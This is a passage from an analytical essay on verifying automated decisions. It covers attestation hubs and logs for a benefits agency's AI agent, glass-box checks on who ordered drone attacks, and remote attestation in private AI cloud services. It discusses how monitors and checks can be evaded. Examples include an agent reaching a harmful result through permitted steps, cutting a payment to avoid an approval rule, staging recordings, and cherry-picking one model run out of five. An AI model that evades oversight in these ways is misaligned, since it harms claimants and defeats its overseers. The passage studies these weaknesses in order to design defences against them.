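An attestation can be properly signed but false. The hub verifies that the tax authority signed the figure, not that the figure is correct. An employer might have reported two months' pay as one, or a thief might have the authority's key, as the intruder at DigiNotar in effect did. The other two attestations cover different facts, so they don't check the income. If the income is wrong, the hub stops the payment even when both of them are true. The agency could require a second source for the income, such as the employer, but that would help only if the employer's figure didn't come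 from the same faulty payroll return.

Facts can also change between the check and the action. For example, the tribunal might attest at 10:01 that no appeal is open, the claimant might file one at 10:02, and the hub might stop her payments at 10:04. An expiry time shortens this gap but doesn't eliminate it. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short validity periods or a second check immediately before the action. If the periods are too short, though, the first attestation may expire while the agent is waiting for the third.

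A harmful plan may consist of steps that the rules permit. Suppose the agency tells its agent to reduce spending, and the agent finds that a claimant's brother uses her address for his post. The agent adds him to her household, which the rules allow because official records show him at that address. The tax authority then truthfully attests a combined income of 3,100, and the hub permits the agent to stop her payments. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub doesn't compare an agent's declared intent with what people want, and suggests human review of unusual patterns. Reviewers can't look at everything, and NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking. A monitor reading a log might notice that the agent had added relatives to hundreds of households in one week, even though each step looked normal.

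Finally, someone has to decide which actions need approval. If the agency requires approval for stopping a payment but not for reducing one, the agent could cut a payment from 600 a month to 1 without asking the hub. The same people also have to get the rule right. If the law sets a higher limit for households with a disabled child but the rule applies a limit of 1,800 to everybody, the hub will enforce the mistake every time. Salfeld-Nebgen considers the choice of actions and evidence the main open problem, and more a matter of judgement than of technology.

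### Preventing harm or detecting it

Approval in advance makes every covered action wait for the slowest source. A delay of a few hours rarely matters for a monthly payment, but waiting a day for an emergency grant harms a family that has no money for food. A log adds little or no delay, and publishing a day's hashes can cost less than a dollar. An approval hub needs several organisations to run services that answer questions about individual cases, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that this may cost too much for routine actions.

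Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends largely on how much of the harm is irreversible. Suppose the agent proposes to stop 1,000 payments and is wrong about 10 of them. Each wrong stop costs the claimant 600 in missed support, which the agency can pay back, and does another 400 worth of damage that it can't repair, such as an eviction. If a log leads to back payment in 8 of the 10 cases, the remaining harm is

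$$10 \times 1000 - 8 \times 600 = 5200$$

If a hub blocks 8 of the 10 instead, the remaining harm is

$$2 \times 1000 = 2000$$

The hub saves an extra 3,200, so it is worth up to 3.20 per proposed stop. If the agency could repair all the harm by paying back the 600, either design would leave 1,200 of harm, and the hub would only add cost. This calculation omits the time and effort claimants spend getting their money back, which favours the hub, and the hub's delay of the 990 correct stops, which counts against it.

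The designs also behave differently in a breakdown. If a log goes offline, the agent can usually keep working and submit its entries later, unless a bank or another relying party insists on a receipt first. If the hub or one of its sources goes offline, covered actions stop. With a hub and three sources that are each available 99 percent of the time, independently of one another, all four are available

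$$0.99^4 \approx 96.1\%$$

of the time, so about one request in 25 has to wait. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, likewise requires a system to refuse an action if the agent's credential has expired or the rules are unavailable. This protects people whose payments the agent wants to stop, because the money keeps arriving. For people waiting for a grant, the same default means they get nothing. The agency might therefore need an emergency procedure for grants, with a caseworker who can approve a small payment and answer for it.

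A compromised hub is more dangerous than a compromised log. An intruder who controls the hub can stop everyone's benefits, because the payment system follows the hub's instructions, whereas control of a log only allows someone to hide a wrong decision or show different versions to different people. The hub's intruder couldn't forge the tax authority's signature, so anyone who examined the hub's decisions would find the attestations missing, but by then the payments would already have stopped. To prevent that, the payment system would have to check the attestations itself.

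## Designs that combine a log with a trusted authority

Some designs combine a log with a trusted authority so that each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. One uses a hash to make any later change to a secret record detectable, and only an authority ever reads that record. Another logs the software a system runs instead of each decision it makes, and relies on a chip maker to vouch for what is running.

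### Checking who ordered a drone attack

Armed drones are a hard test for any such design because their owners keep almost everything about them secret. A treaty might ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves but allow drones that a person controls remotely, and the two can be the same aircraft with different software. Few armed forces would let inspectors read that software, and *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that the owner could load a different version soon after the inspection.

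Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, therefore proposed checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it. With the details that Altmann added later, the scheme works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
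2. A device at the station hashes the last part of the recording, up to the order to fire, and stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open for anyone to study.
3. Another glass box on the drone detects the shot. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately after the shot, it also receives the station's hash over the radio link.
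4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes. The recordings stay with the state.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation requests some of them and hashes them again.

In the 2013 version, the organisation asks for a recording only if it has evidence of a violation. Altmann also lets it request recordings of randomly chosen attacks. A drone that destroys itself in the attack can't bring a box back, so it sends its data beforehand to the control station, which stores both hashes.

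These hashes don't need the secret random value that protects the claimant's number, because nobody could guess several minutes of video. Altmann expects a leak of them to give an enemy nothing useful. That seems slightly optimistic, since the times stored with the hashes would show when the state had attacked and how often.

### What the hashes and times prove

Suppose the station's box records an order to fire at 14:03:07 and the drone's box records a shot at 14:03:09. If the state later hands over a recording with the right hash, it must be the one the station made that day, so the state can't have edited it after being accused of a violation.

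The times show that the order could have caused the shot. If the drone had fired at 14:03:05, an order two seconds later couldn't have caused it. This comparison works only if the clocks are accurate enough to show which event came first.

If the drone's box also holds the station's hash, the drone and the station were in contact around the time of the attack. A missing hash is suspicious but doesn't prove that the drone acted alone, since the link could have failed just after the order arrived.

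None of these checks identifies the person who gave the order, which Gubrud and Altmann admit is difficult to prove. They settle for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge, and suggest that the operator and commander each carry a physical key required to operate the weapon.

### How a state could cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to leave no recording. A state could use a drone that it never registered, or disconnect the glass boxes before an attack. The treaty organisation would then have no hash and would have to learn about the attack some other way. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. If the organisation could show that the state had attacked at 14:03, and none of the state's boxes had an entry for that time, the gap would count against the state. But if both sides in a war flew the same model of drone, each could blame the other. Inspectors could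 also compare the number of missiles a unit had used with the number of launches recorded in its boxes.

A staged recording would pass the hash check, because the glass box hashes whatever it receives. For example, the drone could choose a target by itself while the station's software plays old footage of an operator's hands into the recorder and issues an order a moment before the shot. The state would have to fake the recording in real time, because it can't swap in a better one later, and the fake would have to agree with the drone's own data. Investigators would find the fraud if the operator's screen showed a road that the drone's camera never filmed, but they might miss it if the state fed the real camera footage to the console.

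A state may not need to forge anything, because it could employ a real operator who presses the button whenever the computer suggests a target. Gubrud and Altmann want the treaty to require that commanders have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. A hash can't show whether a commander used that information, so somebody has to watch the recording and notice, for example, that the operator approved 30 targets in a minute.

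Finally, the state could refuse to hand over a recording, and the hash would prove only that the recording had existed. Suppose 20 of a state's 1,000 recorded attacks were autonomous, and the organisation requested 100 recordings at random. The request would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. If the state hadn't staged that recording, it would have to incriminate itself or refuse. A treaty could treat refusal as a violation, just as a tribunal could hold a closed field against the benefits agency. But the organisation can't seize files from a sovereign state, and some states would refuse because the recording contained real military secrets.

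Altmann thinks the technology is a small obstacle and the lack of political will a large one. Even so, eleven years after the original proposal, he was still calling for systematic study of cheating and ways to prevent it, and for the glass boxes to be developed and tested.

States would also have to trust the treaty organisation, which holds the only outside copy of the hashes. A corrupt official could replace a hash and accuse the state of forgery. The organisation could prevent this by putting the hashes in a Merkle tree, giving the state a receipt, and publishing the tree head after each round of inspections for witnesses in several countries to countersign. Other states could then check that the hashes hadn't changed without seeing when any attack took place.

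### Evidence from wreckage and from code

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the state's own recordings. Possible signs that a weapon acted autonomously include reacting faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones adapting together to events that nobody could have planned for. Investigators can also examine drones that have crashed or that the enemy has shot down. If a drone has no way to receive commands, it probably acted autonomously.

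This approach can uncover attacks that no glass box recorded, but the clues are often ambiguous. Drones following preprogrammed routes can look like a coordinated swarm, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy. Mittelsteadt (2021) is more cautious in *AI Verification*, a review of inspection methods from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. This caution seems right for the cheap drones that investigators are most likely to find.

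Mittelsteadt also proposes a way to inspect software without reading all of it. Inspectors would examine only the part that fires the weapon and trace where its commands come from. They would treat every part they couldn't see, including the operating system, as if it contained AI. The drone would pass inspection if a command to fire could come only from a human operator, through a checkpoint whose code they had read, and would fail if it could come from any of the unseen parts. Many existing weapons would need a redesign to separate their parts this cleanly.

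The inspectors would hash the code they had approved, then hash the code again on their next visit to check whether it had changed. The owner could still change the code after one visit and restore it before the next. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests a device that stays on the weapon, hashes the weapon's software from time to time and broadcasts the result. The review describes this device as theoretical, and assumes that a determined state with enough resources could find ways to deceive inspectors. The aim is to detect cheating early enough to respond, or at least to leave cheaters unsure whether they will be caught.

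### How a chip vouches for software

Some cloud servers already have something close to the device Mittelsteadt imagined. Their processors provide remote attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, explains how this works in a service that summarises WhatsApp messages with AI.

When a server starts, a security processor inside the main chip hashes the firmware and the core of the operating system. Each layer of software then checks the hash of the next before loading it. When a user's phone connects, it sends a random number. The server creates a new pair of keys, and the chip signs a report that, in simplified form, looks like this:

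$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{software}) \,\|\, H(\text{public key}) \,\|\, H(\text{random number})\big)$$

The phone checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker's root key, which is built into the app. The random number shows that the report is new. The hash of the public key ties the report to this connection, so a dishonest server can't present an honest server's report and receive the messages itself. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the messages so that only software inside that protected area can read them.

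But the phone can't determine from a hash whether the software is safe. The company could write a version that copies messages and run it only for one journalist. To make such a version hard to hide, the phone rejects any software whose hash isn't in the log, much as a browser rejects a certificate without promises from certificate logs to list it. The company can still run a bad version, but only after listing it where other people can find it.

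### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of this kind, introduced in 2024, that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request only for servers whose software appears in a public append-only log. The servers delete each request after answering it and have no remote login that would let Apple's staff see users' data. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

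Apple promises to publish every version of the server software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already out. Outsiders may see only a hash while a version is in use. If Apple logged a harmful version, researchers might not discover the harm for weeks, but Apple couldn't later deny approving it. Researchers can run a version of the software on their own Macs. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released source code for key components and offered rewards of \$50,000 to \$1 million for serious flaws. Researchers have found at least one such flaw, and *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that Apple paid for it in August 2026.

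Users still depend on Apple to make the servers' chips, keep the log and write the phone software that does the checking. Apple photographs server components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors later checks at the data centre. According to Apple, an independent auditor also examined its controls over the system that prepares servers for use. Outsiders can't use the log to repeat either kind of check, so they have to trust the observer and the auditor.

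In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's servers, with chips from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Apple keeps an append-only list of all the hardware involved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, at least two independent vendors have to vouch for the software. One dishonest vendor therefore can't falsely vouch for software on its own, although it could still build a leak into its own chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Google and Apple also developed open-source host software that outsiders can inspect.

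### How WhatsApp and Google differ

Cloudflare, not Meta, keeps the log for WhatsApp's AI service, so Meta can't add or remove an entry by itself. But Meta says the log is a simple signed list rather than a Merkle tree, so WhatsApp lacks the compact proofs that would show whether Cloudflare had kept the list intact. Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), therefore notes that the design relies on a central honest party.

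Meta releases the server programs to eligible researchers but keeps the AI models and their written instructions private. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), another review of the service, confirms that Cloudflare logs only hashes of those instructions. A researcher could tell that Meta had changed the instructions but couldn't read the new ones, which would be a serious gap for the benefits agent.

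Trail of Bits found 28 issues in the service, eight of them high-severity. Attestation reports weren't guaranteed to be fresh. They also weren't tied to Meta's own machines, so a suitable chip in an attacker's laboratory might have passed. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the server image, which made it harder to review. Meta's updated paper addresses the first problem with a random number from the phone, meant to ensure that reports are fresh, and the second with a log of authorised machines.

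Google built a similar system for Android phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any requests. But Google's own servers check the attestation, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from NCC Group. The phone relies on a key that those servers release only to approved software. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later version.

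| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google, in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | The user's device | Google's servers |
| What outsiders can inspect | All server programs, and source code for some | Server programs, if Meta accepts them as researchers | Published hashes, with fuller access for hired auditors |
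| Whose chips users have to trust | Apple's, or Intel's, Nvidia's and Google's for requests on Google's servers | AMD's and Nvidia's | AMD's and Google's |

Anderson and colleagues spent 100 working days on Google's system and concluded that it strongly protects against a rogue employee. They also concluded that Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for instance by approving a modified server that sent copies elsewhere.

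Some trust in the chip maker is unavoidable in all three systems. A processor needs access to the data it works on, so its designer could always add a hidden way to copy that data. Anderson and colleagues explain that methods for computing on encrypted data, or for splitting the work so that no single company sees everything, are still far too slow for modern AI. Someone who stole a chip maker's root key could also sign reports for servers that had no protection. Some risks remain even if the chip maker is honest and its key is safe. Meta notes that AMD excludes some attacks from its guarantees, including ones that infer secrets from how a program uses the processor's cache.

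### A sealed recording of the refusal

The benefits agency could use a version of the glass boxes for its refusals. Its agent would record each run in full, including the payslips, the figure the other program extracted from them, and the agent's instructions. A glass box would hash the recording together with a secret random value and immediately send the hash to the national archive's log. Only the benefits inspectorate could demand the recording.

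If the inspectorate opened the recording of the housing claim, it would see that the payslips showed 1,490 and the agent used 1,940. The hash would show that nobody had changed the recording since that night. The claimant is better placed than a treaty organisation to expose an unrecorded decision, because she has the refusal letter. An agency that refuses to cooperate is also easier to deal with than a state, because a court can order it to hand over the file.

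### A log of the agent's versions

The agency could also run its agent on attested servers and log every version, including the model, the instructions, the program that reads payslips and the income limit. The claimant's phone would then send her payslips only to a logged version, so the check would happen before any refusal. Somebody other than the agency should supply the program on her phone, because the agency could otherwise weaken the check. Claimants who post paper payslips would not have this protection.

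The agent could sign each refusal letter with a key that exists only inside the protected hardware, so that the letter would show which version had produced it. But the claimant would still not know whether that version had read her payslips correctly. The chip attests only that the approved software was running, even if that software misreads 1,490 as 1,940 every time.

Settings from outside the logged software can also change what a program does. Trail of Bits found that someone could compromise WhatsApp's protected servers through values passed to them from outside. If the agency supplied the income limit as an outside setting, it could lower the limit from 1,800 to 1,400 without logging a new version.

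Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. The agency could run the claim five times, get four grants and a refusal, and send only the refusal. All five results would have valid signatures from the same version. The claimant would learn about the four grants only if something outside the agency's control had recorded every run.

Apple's system wouldn't help her there, because it deliberately keeps nothing about a request after answering it. That is good for private messages, but a benefits tribunal would have no evidence to examine. The agency would therefore need the sealed recordings as well as the log of versions:

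| | From the sealed recording and its logged hash | From the log of versions |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate | What the agent read and did, and that nobody has edited the recording since | Which version ran, and how it behaves in tests |
| The claimant | That a recording of her case exists, if she has a receipt for its hash | That a logged version received her payslips and signed her letter |
| The public | How many recordings exist, but not what they contain | When the agency changed the agent, and what changed if it publishes the software |

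With both records, the inspectorate could load the version that made the decision and give it the claimant's payslips again. If the agent read 1,940 on nearly every attempt, the fault would probably affect other people with similar payslips, and the log would show when the agency had introduced and replaced that version. The inspectorate could then reopen the refusals from that period without waiting for each claimant to appeal. If the agent read 1,490 on every attempt, the inspectorate would have to look in the recording for whatever had been different that night.
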